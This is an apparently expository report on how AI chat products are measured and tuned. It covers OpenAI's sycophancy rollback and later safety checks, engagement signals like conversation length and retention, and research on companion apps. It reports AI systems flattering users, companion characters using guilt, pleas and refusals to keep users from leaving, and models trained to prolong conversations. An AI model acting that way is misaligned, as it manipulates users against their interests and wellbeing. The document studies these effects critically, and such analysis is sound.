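In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. A few days earlier,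 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that the company would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the new default model in August, contains the clearest evidence of a change. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts that might elicit flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better).

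OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests by grading a random sample of answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This grading addresses one failure that OpenAI had admitted in May, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. A live test can detect it if someone grades the answers rather than only measuring users' reactions.

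The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The live results were preliminary, and OpenAI gave only the relative change, so outsiders can't tell how common sycophancy remained. The comparison was also with GPT-4o, which was known to be sycophantic. And if OpenAI graded the live answers by the same method it had used to train GPT-5, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detected. GPT-4o remained available to some users for another six months. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

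Later safety reports focus on related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. OpenAI then added tests for delusions, mania and unhealthy emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch checks and began looking for such harms in A/B tests.

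| Model | Sycophancy result | Other harms checked in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 69% lower for free users, 75% for paying users | None reported alongside it |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | None | Possible rise in emotional reliance; slight improvement on mental health; no clear change on self-harm |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None in the safety section | No increase observed in the same three harms |
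| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | No section on it | No increase observed in the same three harms |

These live checks are weak at detecting rare harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that its estimates have wide error bars because bad responses are very rare and the A/B tests are small. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a possible rise in emotional reliance compared with the October version, noting that the evidence was uncertain and that the model still did better than the August version. It did not state how large or how certain a rise would have stopped the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports results without making clear what would have changed the launch decision.

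By August 2026, OpenAI had conflicting results from offline and live tests of how one of its new default models, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled self-harm. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers, the model followed OpenAI's policy on self-harm in 90.1% of its messages, a statistically significant drop from its predecessor's 96.7%. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments. The company released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

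As in April 2025, a live test gave reassuring results for a launch that another check had called into question. But this live test looked for the harm itself, whereas the 2025 test had measured whether users were pleased. The simulations were also deliberately extreme, so they can't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. Still, a small live test can miss an increase in a rare harm.

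OpenAI has another check that doesn't depend on users' reactions. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and automatically labeled the results for prohibited content and deception. This method can cover many ordinary conversations before anyone uses the new model. But because it replaces only the last answer, it can't show how a user would respond or what effect several weeks of the new model's answers would have.

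OpenAI has published less about long-term satisfaction. It said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The only measure it named was whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It is unclear whether return visits show usefulness, and HH had reportedly done well on daily returns.

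### Growth targets after the rollback

GPT-5 was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. They said he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had declared an earlier "code orange" that spring to deal with sycophancy.

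A more urgent alert followed on December 1. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) describes a "code red" to improve ChatGPT amid pressure from Google, investors and users. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the effort was to last eight weeks. Some of its aims had little to do with pleasing users in the moment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025), Altman's memo called for ChatGPT to answer faster, more reliably and on a wider range of questions.

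But Schechner and colleagues report that the memo's top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", for example to reach the top of rankings such as Arena's. They interpret this as a return to the kind of training that made GPT-4o sycophantic. "Better use" could also mean learning more from complaints, which often identify real errors, or combining ratings with other evidence. The mention of Arena makes the first interpretation more plausible, since models rise in those rankings by winning votes.

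OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too influential. The newspaper reports show that the company's main measures of success still included daily use and users' votes after it had introduced sycophancy tests, but they don't show that either growth push made a later model more sycophantic.

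### Were the metrics wrong, or was a guardrail missing?

The more charitable interpretation of the April update is that OpenAI's metrics were sound and its process lacked one safeguard. Lambert takes roughly this view, arguing that the company had perhaps hundreds of signals suggesting that the model was better and no measure of the one respect in which it was worse. He also says the update may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the averages were accurate for most conversations, and a sycophancy test could have caught the exception. The GPT-5 results show that such a test was feasible within four months.

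Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train models' behavior at several labs told him that they don't consider user retention at all. Their account is compatible with what employees told the *Times*, since the managers who decide on a launch may look at return rates even if the researchers who train the model do not.

The missing guardrail explains how HH passed the review, but not why OpenAI had trained a model like HH or why it ranked first in the test. Users apparently liked the flattery, so the metrics counted a defect as an improvement. A guardrail would still leave an incentive to flatter users up to its limit. Suppose a company rejects any version that flatters users in more than 5% of its answers, and that flattery raises daily returns. Among otherwise equal versions at 1%, 3% and 4.9%, the one at 4.9% will have the highest return rate.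 With GPT-5, OpenAI went beyond a guardrail by penalizing sycophancy during training.

Averages also hide harms to small groups. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not established how many of them ChatGPT made worse. At that rate, a test group of 50,000 users would include about 35 such people, and even if all of them were seriously harmed, the group's average rating and return rate would hardly change.

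A guardrail also requires someone to know what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for finding problems that nobody has listed. AI judges search real conversations for signs that a user's mood is worsening, then look for a model mistake that might explain it. Conversations flagged this way are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The judges sometimes find faults that users seem not to have noticed, but the search still begins with users who become upset, so it might miss problems in conversations that users enjoy, such as those that thrilled the people who wrote to Altman in March 2025.

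## Clicks, copies and conversation length as signs of answer quality

An *implicit signal* is behavior that a company reads as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question or ending a session. Few people rate answers, but every user leaves a record of what they did, so these signals cover the many users who never click thumbs up or down. However, the company has to guess what the behavior means, and the obvious guess can be wrong. Search companies had this problem well before AI assistants became popular.

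### The Bing ranking bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% because users who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because users also clicked on more ads, which looked relevant next to such bad results. Both increases seemed to serve Bing's main business goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

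The short-term measures in this experiment rose because users were frustrated, not because they felt the immediate pleasure that the argument against short tests assumes. A company that judged the experiment by queries and revenue would have launched a version that users disliked from the first search.

Kohavi and colleagues explained the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

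distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users in an A/B test can't show whether the product improved, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Sessions per user should rise if the product improves, since satisfied people come back with other questions. Queries per session should usually fall, since people using a better search engine need fewer attempts to answer each question.

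Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that forces people to search again raises the average to 2.2 queries per session, and the total rises to 22. If some users then lose patience and the average falls to 8 sessions, the total drops to 17.6. A short test would catch the extra queries but could easily end before the number of sessions fell. Bing later made its results worse on purpose to study this. In the outcome cited by Sigerson and colleagues, users worked harder at refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

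Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's launch criterion. They recommended reducing queries per session only if users still completed their tasks, because people also enter fewer queries when they give up.

### Good abandonment

A user who searches for the boiling point of ethanol may leave without clicking anything because the results page already shows 78 °C. Search specialists call this *good abandonment*. It looks the same in the logs as bad abandonment, in which the user sees nothing useful and gives up.

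On a traditional search page, good abandonment is an exception because most results are links, and a person who finds a promising one usually clicks on it. An AI assistant puts the answer in its reply, so the user often has no reason to click on anything. Successful and failed conversations therefore both normally end with the user leaving after the last reply. A company that treats every departure as a failure will penalize answers that solved the user's problem.

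### The same signal from opposite users

Every common implicit signal has this ambiguity. The following examples are invented.

| Signal | A satisfied user | A dissatisfied user |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copies a cover letter and sends it | Copies a confusing answer into another chatbot to ask what it means |
| Regenerating | Likes a birthday poem and wants a second one to choose from | Wants a new answer because the first ignored half the question |
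| Rephrasing | Got a good recipe for four and repeats the request for six | Asks the same question a third way because the assistant keeps misunderstanding |
| Follow-up question | Understands how mortgages work and asks about fixed rates | Asks what the explanation meant |
| Time spent | Reads a detailed explanation with interest | Searches a long answer for the one figure that matters |
| Abandonment | Learns the right oven temperature and starts cooking | Gives up and phones a friend |
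| Conversation length | Practices Spanish for 40 messages | Needs 40 messages to fix one spreadsheet formula |

An ambiguous signal can still be useful if one kind of user produces most of it. If eight in ten regenerations come from disappointed users, a fall in regenerations is probably good news. But the proportion depends on the task. People may regenerate a poem out of curiosity, but they rarely do that with an answer about taxes. A company would need to check the proportion for each type of task, for example by asking a sample of users why they regenerated.

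### Microsoft's metric framework

Microsoft's framework for evaluating language-model features follows each request through a funnel. It counts how often the software calls the model, how many responses users see, how many they accept, and how many they keep after a set time. These steps are fairly clear in a word processor, where the user accepts a response by putting it in the document and keeps it by leaving it there. The company can also measure how much of the text the user changed.

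A chat has no document, so the framework defines acceptance more loosely. A response counts as accepted if the user gives it a thumbs-up, benefits from a link in it, or returns to the bot for more information. The last criterion counts follow-up questions as successes, even though people also ask them when an answer is vague.

The framework detects rephrasing through *edit distance*, commonly the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Changing "flights to Rome in May" to "flights to Rome in June" takes only four edits, but it may be a new request from someone who was happy with the first answer. A dissatisfied user who tries "cheapest way to get to Rome this spring" has changed far more characters while asking for much the same thing, so a company can't use edit distance alone to identify which user the assistant failed.

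Microsoft lists the length of conversations under retention, alongside the number of conversations and the number of days on which people use the feature. The Bing bug suggests that length should be listed separately. The number of conversations resembles sessions per user, which should rise, but length resembles queries per session, which may rise because the assistant is failing. Still, the framework doesn't require a team to launch a feature because conversations got longer. Microsoft recommends judging features by a measure of the whole product's usefulness and using these narrower metrics to see what the feature contributed.

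### Chai's training for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made conversation length a target.

They started with a chatbot based on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned on novels. Then they trained a much smaller reward model on past conversations to predict whether a response would keep the user talking. In the version they settled on, a response counted as a success if the user sent at least two more messages. For each reply, the chatbot drafted four responses and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same.

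These labels treat the last responses in every conversation as failures, which would be a poor rule for an assistant that answers questions. The rule makes more sense for an entertainment app, where people may leave because they are bored, though they may also leave a conversation they enjoyed because it is time for dinner.

In a short A/B test by Irvine and colleagues, a reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 51%. A second reward model, which predicted whether users would ask for a different response, lengthened them by 21%. The researchers then ran a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. They compared a chatbot without a reward model to chatbots with smaller reward models trained on one or both signals.

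| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in regeneration rate | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three versions lengthened conversations and improved retention, but the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The version that avoided responses users wanted to replace lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, yet it appeared to improve retention twice as much. The two retention estimates have margins of about 4.5 points each. If those are standard errors, the gap of 12.6 points is about two standard errors wide, so it is unlikely but possible that chance explains it. The paper also still has an "X" in place of several numbers, which is another reason not to rely on small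 differences.

In another experiment, selecting for responses with a predicted rating of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but selecting for four stars had no clear effect. This suggests that avoiding bad responses is valuable. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, so a better model that answers more slowly could lose a test based on conversation length.

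Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, how often they regenerated responses and whether they returned. They didn't measure whether people felt less lonely or slept less, so the test can't show how the extra conversation affected them.

### Later evidence on conversation length

Data from Microsoft's social chatbot Zo seem to contradict Chai's findings. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Long conversations may have exhausted people's interest in Zo. But an average over one or two sessions varies more than an average over fifty, so people with few sessions will be overrepresented among the longest averages even if session length doesn't affect whether they return. Chai's randomized test is better evidence of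 cause and effect.

Nie and colleagues used predictions of continued conversation and of thumbs-ups to help choose training examples for Meta's characters, but concluded that neither was safe to use as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The rate of positive signals varied greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognizing the type of conversation instead of the quality of the response. It could also base its prediction on the user's mood in earlier messages. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so models that predicted thumbs-ups gave higher scores to wordy responses than to useful questions.

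Slingshot AI has nevertheless used predicted behavior in training its mental-health chatbot, Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a composite measure that includes a model's estimate of whether the user will return, based on a finished conversation.

Troubling evidence about long conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. A language model labeled each message for features such as flattery, romantic interest and delusional beliefs. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after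 one in which the chatbot implied it was sentient.

These people aren't representative of chatbot users, and the correlations don't show that romantic or mystical talk kept them chatting. Someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to declare love and to keep typing. But the logs show that a conversation can be long because it is going badly wrong. A company that used length to measure success would have ranked some of these conversations among its best.

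### Reading satisfaction from the text

A language model can read users' messages as well as count them. "Thanks, that worked" and "no, I meant the other file" are both follow-up messages, but only the first suggests that the answer was good. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), a model learned from labeled examples what satisfied and dissatisfied users tend to say, turned these patterns into a rubric, and scored new conversations against it. This was more accurate than methods that compare numerical representations of the text, and developers could see which rubric items had raised or lowered a score.

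Accuracy figures for such methods can be misleading. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 was right about whether users had expressed satisfaction 91.7% of the time. But its precision and recall were only around 73%, so about a quarter of its detections were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the real cases. These figures imply that users had expressed satisfaction in only about 15% of the examples, so a program that never detected any would have been right about 85% of the time.

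The choice of criteria matters too. *WildFeedback* counts thanks, praise and friendly endings as satisfaction, and also "compliance", meaning that the user follows the assistant's suggestions. A user who sends an ex-partner a message written by a chatbot would therefore count as satisfied even if the message had disastrous results.

*LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that asking a model directly how satisfied someone was gave less accurate results than assigning every conversation the average score. Asking the model eight narrower questions, then adjusting for how each human judge used the scale, roughly halved the error. Halving the typical error cuts the squared error to a quarter, so the method accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judges' scores. The share of factually correct sentences predicted satisfaction no better than the direct question did.

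*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from the people who had the conversations. Ninety Chinese users who were planning meals, gifts, trips or lessons rated 6,474 assistant replies from one to five. Scores from language models without information about the user correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A model that also had notes on the user's tastes and past ratings reached 0.36. Much of that gain may come from knowing how generously someone rates, because simply reusing one of the user's earlier scores reached 0.33.

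A satisfaction model that correlates only weakly with individual ratings can still be useful in an A/B test, because random errors largely cancel out across thousands of users. Systematic errors don't cancel out. For example, users may thank a new version more often because it is more polite, and a model that treats thanks as a sign of satisfaction would then rate it higher even if its answers are no better.

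### Follow-up messages as training data

Developers also want to train models on users' follow-up messages, since a complaint often explains what was wrong with the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sorts negative follow-ups into rephrased requests, statements that the answer was wrong, corrections that explain how to fix it, and requests for missing information. The researchers hand-labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained some kind of feedback.

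Finding that feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some users also praised the model for complying with a harmful request, apparently to encourage it to continue, so a developer who rewarded every praised response would reward that compliance too.

The researchers then tested whether using complaints in training could improve a model. They took 20,000 exchanges in which users seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, once from the original request alone and once with the complaint included. They trained two smaller models on each version, using conversations from two sources, which gave four comparisons. Including the complaint raised scores on a test of short questions in three of the four comparisons. On a test of longer and more detailed requests,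 it lowered them in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

This may be because complaints often contain details the user had left out of the request. A model trained on such examples may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a request is vague but does harm when the user has already specified exactly what they want. On the longer requests, training on exchanges chosen because of a complaint also worked no better than training on exchanges chosen at random. The complaints still helped identify where the models had failed, but training on them didn't reliably fix the failures.

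### When a change produces its own signal

*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes an A/B test of a shopping assistant whose developers wanted customers to exchange more messages with it. The new version gathered more information from shoppers before recommending products. Conversations got longer, and the developers called them more engaging, but any increase in the share that led to a purchase was too small to distinguish from chance. The longer conversations are weak evidence that shoppers liked the new version, because an assistant that asks more questions will usually get more answers.

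An implicit signal is trustworthy only if the change under test cannot produce it without first making the product better for the user. The number of searches failed this condition during Bing's bug because bad results made users search more. One added sentence can similarly inflate a chatbot's reply rate. Suppose 30% of answers get a reply, and a new version ends each answer with "Shall I put this in a table?" If one in ten of the users who would have left now types "yes", the reply rate rises to 37% with no improvement in the answers.

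The same signal can be good evidence of answer quality in one test and poor evidence in another. Copying is informative when a company compares two models behind the same interface, but not when one version also has a larger copy button. Time spent reading is weak evidence when a change makes answers longer. A result is more convincing when it goes against the change's direct effect on the metric. For example, if a company removes the question at the end of each answer and users still send as many follow-ups, those users probably have their own reasons to continue.

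Signals that depend on what the user does later, such as whether accepted code stays in a program or whether the user returns another day, are harder to produce this way. A chatbot can't prompt a reply from someone who has closed the app, but it can still give that person a reason to come back, and that reason may be useful advice or flattery.

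## Whether returning users show that a product helps them

*Retention* is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day, a week or three months. It is better evidence that a product helps than a click or a long conversation, because a user who returns has had time to think about the earlier answers and chosen the product again. But people also return to products that don't help them.

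### What retention counts

Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant for the first time on a Monday. If 400 of them use it on Tuesday, next-day retention is 40%. If 550 use it at least once over the next seven days, weekly retention is 55%. If 300 use it in the thirteenth week, three-month retention is 30%. Someone who opens the assistant once a month to check a bill will usually count as lost on Tuesday but may count as retained in the thirteenth week.

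Companies that sell subscriptions can count how many customers keep paying. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which draws on credit card data, found that 89% of ChatGPT's subscribers were still paying after one quarter and 74% after three. Most other AI tools kept 20 to 40% of theirs after three quarters. Some subscribers who still pay may have stopped using the product and forgotten to cancel.

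Retention differs from time spent. Someone who asks one quick question every day has perfect daily retention but may spend only seven minutes a week on the product. Someone who talks to a companion character for three hours every Sunday spends about 25 times as long but never returns the next day. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms, yet lose many of their users over time.

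Whether users return is also different from whether they are satisfied. A traveler may love the itinerary an assistant planned and have no reason to return until next summer. A clerk may use an assistant every day because it is the only one her employer allows, even though she dislikes it.

### The case for counting returns

OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It says less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview, the host gave OpenAI's Nick Turley 100 points to divide among all possible metrics. Turley put them all on long-term retention and said users returning after three months was the sign of lasting value. The return rate on which HH did well and the use that OpenAI aimed to raise by 5% in late 2025 were both daily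 measures, which cover a much shorter period.

There are good reasons to trust return rates. People who get bad answers can usually switch to a rival assistant easily. Return data covers every user, whereas very few users rate answers. Returns are also harder to inflate than clicks. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users came back less often.

However, retention responds slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social networks, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size, so a one-week test measures only a small part of it.

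### Whether better models bring people back

Use often rises after a new model launches, but so do advertising and press coverage. If everyone gets the model at once, there is no control group to separate its effect from theirs. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes a method that relies on models being better at some tasks than others.

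The method gives each user a quality score, Σ *w_c q_c*, where *w_c* is the share of the user's work in category *c* and *q_c* is the model's rated quality in that category. Suppose a model scores 4.4 for coding and 3.8 for creative writing. A user who spends 80% of the time coding and 20% writing gets 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 4.28, while a user with the opposite habits gets 3.92. Both use the same version during the same launch campaign, so if the first user then uses the assistant on more days, quality may be the reason. The method subtracts the average score for each version, so that it compares only users of the same version, and adjusts for how active each user was before.

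Tribbia fixes the shares at their values from the first seven weeks so that people who switched to coding because it had improved don't distort the result.

Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, 26 weeks and three model versions. The effect of quality was built into the data, so Tribbia could check the estimates against it. The method recovered 81 to 88% of the effect on active days, and 102% after a correction for noise in the shares. An estimate that ignored differences between versions recovered 63%, and one that used current shares instead of frozen ones recovered 62%. The method's estimate for the risk that users would leave was 36% too large, though the true value was within the margin of error.

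The simulated users met the method's main assumption, that nothing unmeasured affects both what people use the assistant for and how their use changes, but real users may not. If employers start telling programmers to use AI every day, programmers' use will rise faster than novelists', and the method could wrongly attribute the difference to the model's coding ability. The quality scores also come from human raters or other models, so if those raters reward flattery, the method will count it as quality.

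Better answers may reduce return visits if the answers take longer. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent difficult questions to slower reasoning models. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that OpenAI's December 11, 2025 update ended this automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. OpenAI said the change would give users more control.

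The Decoder cites an anonymous source who said the router had reduced daily use because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router's withdrawal is well established, but this explanation rests on one unnamed person. Cost is another possible motive, since the router had raised free users' use of expensive reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Even if daily use fell, some users may have been right to prefer a quick answer to a slightly better one.

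### Why people return to products that don't help them

A product that teaches well can lose users because they no longer need it. If one tutoring app gets a student through algebra in six weeks and another takes four months, the slower app looks better on three-month retention. The problem is smaller for a general assistant, because the student may come back for help with chemistry. But if the assistant teaches someone to write her own spreadsheet formulas, she will stop coming back to ask for them.

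Users may also return out of a habit they regret. A man who opens a companion app at one o'clock every night may wish each morning that he had gone to sleep. His return shows that he wanted to use the app at the time, but the company has no record of his regret. If a change to the app strengthens the habit, retention rises and the company launches the change.

The clerk who is allowed only one assistant causes a different error. She returns whichever version she gets, so her visits don't favor the worse one, but they can't show that it is worse either. If most users are in her position, an A/B test can show no change in retention even though the new version wastes an hour of each user's week.

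A chatbot that flatters users can keep them returning as long as they don't realize it. If it praises a flawed business plan and the business fails, the owner may blame the market and keep using the chatbot. But flattery doesn't always lead to a higher return rate. Ash's "Honest over agreeable" prompt, for example, did well on this measure.

### Whether A/B tests select for keeping users

One argument against A/B testing is that it works like evolution. Developers change AI products constantly; Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had 92 changes in October 2025 alone. A change meant to fix one behavior often alters others, since even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model handles every message. If a company keeps only the changes that raise retention, it also keeps any side effects that contributed to the gain.

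There are easier ways to keep users than making a model more helpful. A model could agree with users, end every answer with a question, or guess when admitting ignorance might send the user to a rival. It could recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free, or teach a little less in each session so that users come back. An A/B test that measures return visits can favor these behaviors even if nobody proposed them.

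However, A/B testing has probably done little to shape models so far, because a yes-or-no decision about each update conveys at most one bit of information.

But weak selection can add up over many updates. Suppose each proposed update changes the share of flattering answers by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that this change correlates at 0.3 with the update's effect on retention. Updates that raise retention will then raise the share of flattering answers by about 0.24 points on average (0.3 × 0.8, where 0.8 is roughly the average of the positive half of a standard bell curve). If 50 of 100 proposed updates pass, the share rises by about 12 points. Noise in the tests would make the rise smaller, and a guardrail could stop it.

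The number of bits a test yields limits how precisely it can specify a model's behavior, but even a one-bit choice between very different candidates can do great harm if it is wrong. If training has already produced one flattering model and one candid model, a single decision determines which of them hundreds of millions of people use.

The concession becomes even weaker when results guide what developers try next. If warm prompts win three tests in a row, the team will probably write warmer ones, and AI agents that draft prompts, as they do for Ash, can do this quickly. The concession no longer holds if a company trains the model on predicted returns, as Slingshot AI has done in part with Ash, because training can convey far more information than launch decisions can.

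### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied the emotional appeals that companion apps make to keep users from leaving. They had GPT-4o play a user of six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. Five of the apps responded with guilt, neediness, a tempting hint or a refusal to let the user go in an average of 37% of conversations, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit doesn't show whether the companies chose this behavior or their models learned it in training.

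To measure how such appeals affect people, the researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell, and randomly varied its reply to the farewell. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a polite goodbye and 3.6 more after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". All five kinds of appeal increased the number of messages. People stayed because they were curious or, with the more forceful appeals, because they were annoyed and wanted to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

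Another 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
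| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 70 |

The comparison supports using retention as a check on crude manipulation. A character that grabs the user by the arm would increase the number of messages, but it might also drive people away, which a company would notice if it tracked how many returned. But the hint, which prolonged conversations most, produced no detectable increase in people's intention to leave. Tracking retention might therefore neither encourage a company to use the hint nor alert it to the manipulation. That conclusion is tentative because nobody recorded whether these people returned, and they judged only one imagined message, whereas someone who sees the same trick every night may eventually tire of it.

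### People who come back for a month or a year

In a month-long trial, OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month than people who spent less, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels.

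The trial did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both chat more and feel lonelier. The randomized comparison is more reassuring, because people assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and did not fare worse. But a difference of under two minutes can't show what several extra hours would do. And since everyone was told to return daily, the trial is evidence about time spent, not retention.

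*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, also describes the link with heavy use as a correlation. It adds that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, whose problems may not show up in averages for the whole platform.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

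In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, and people had never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those versions left people sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

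Wanting the chatbot and liking it usually rose or fell together. Both rose for 45% of participants, and both fell for 18%. But 23% came to want it more and like it less, and the relationship-seeking versions led to about one more such case for every 23 people who used them. Because participants came back on a set schedule, the study could not show whether those who intended to return would do so. Still, the results suggest that a friendlier version could raise retention without making users better off.

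Participants who discussed emotional problems relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations) at the end of the month. They fared no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so the conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, reached 439 of them again about a year later, and recorded who was still using it. The most intensive users at the start were more likely to have stayed. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people. The association was small. Initial use that was one standard deviation higher predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through later use.

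The researchers measured later use, later well-being and time with other people in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Some participants may have turned to the chatbot because they had already lost touch with friends. By the second survey, 108 people had stopped using Character.AI. A company tracking yearly retention would count all of them as losses, including anyone who left because they had found people they would rather spend time with.

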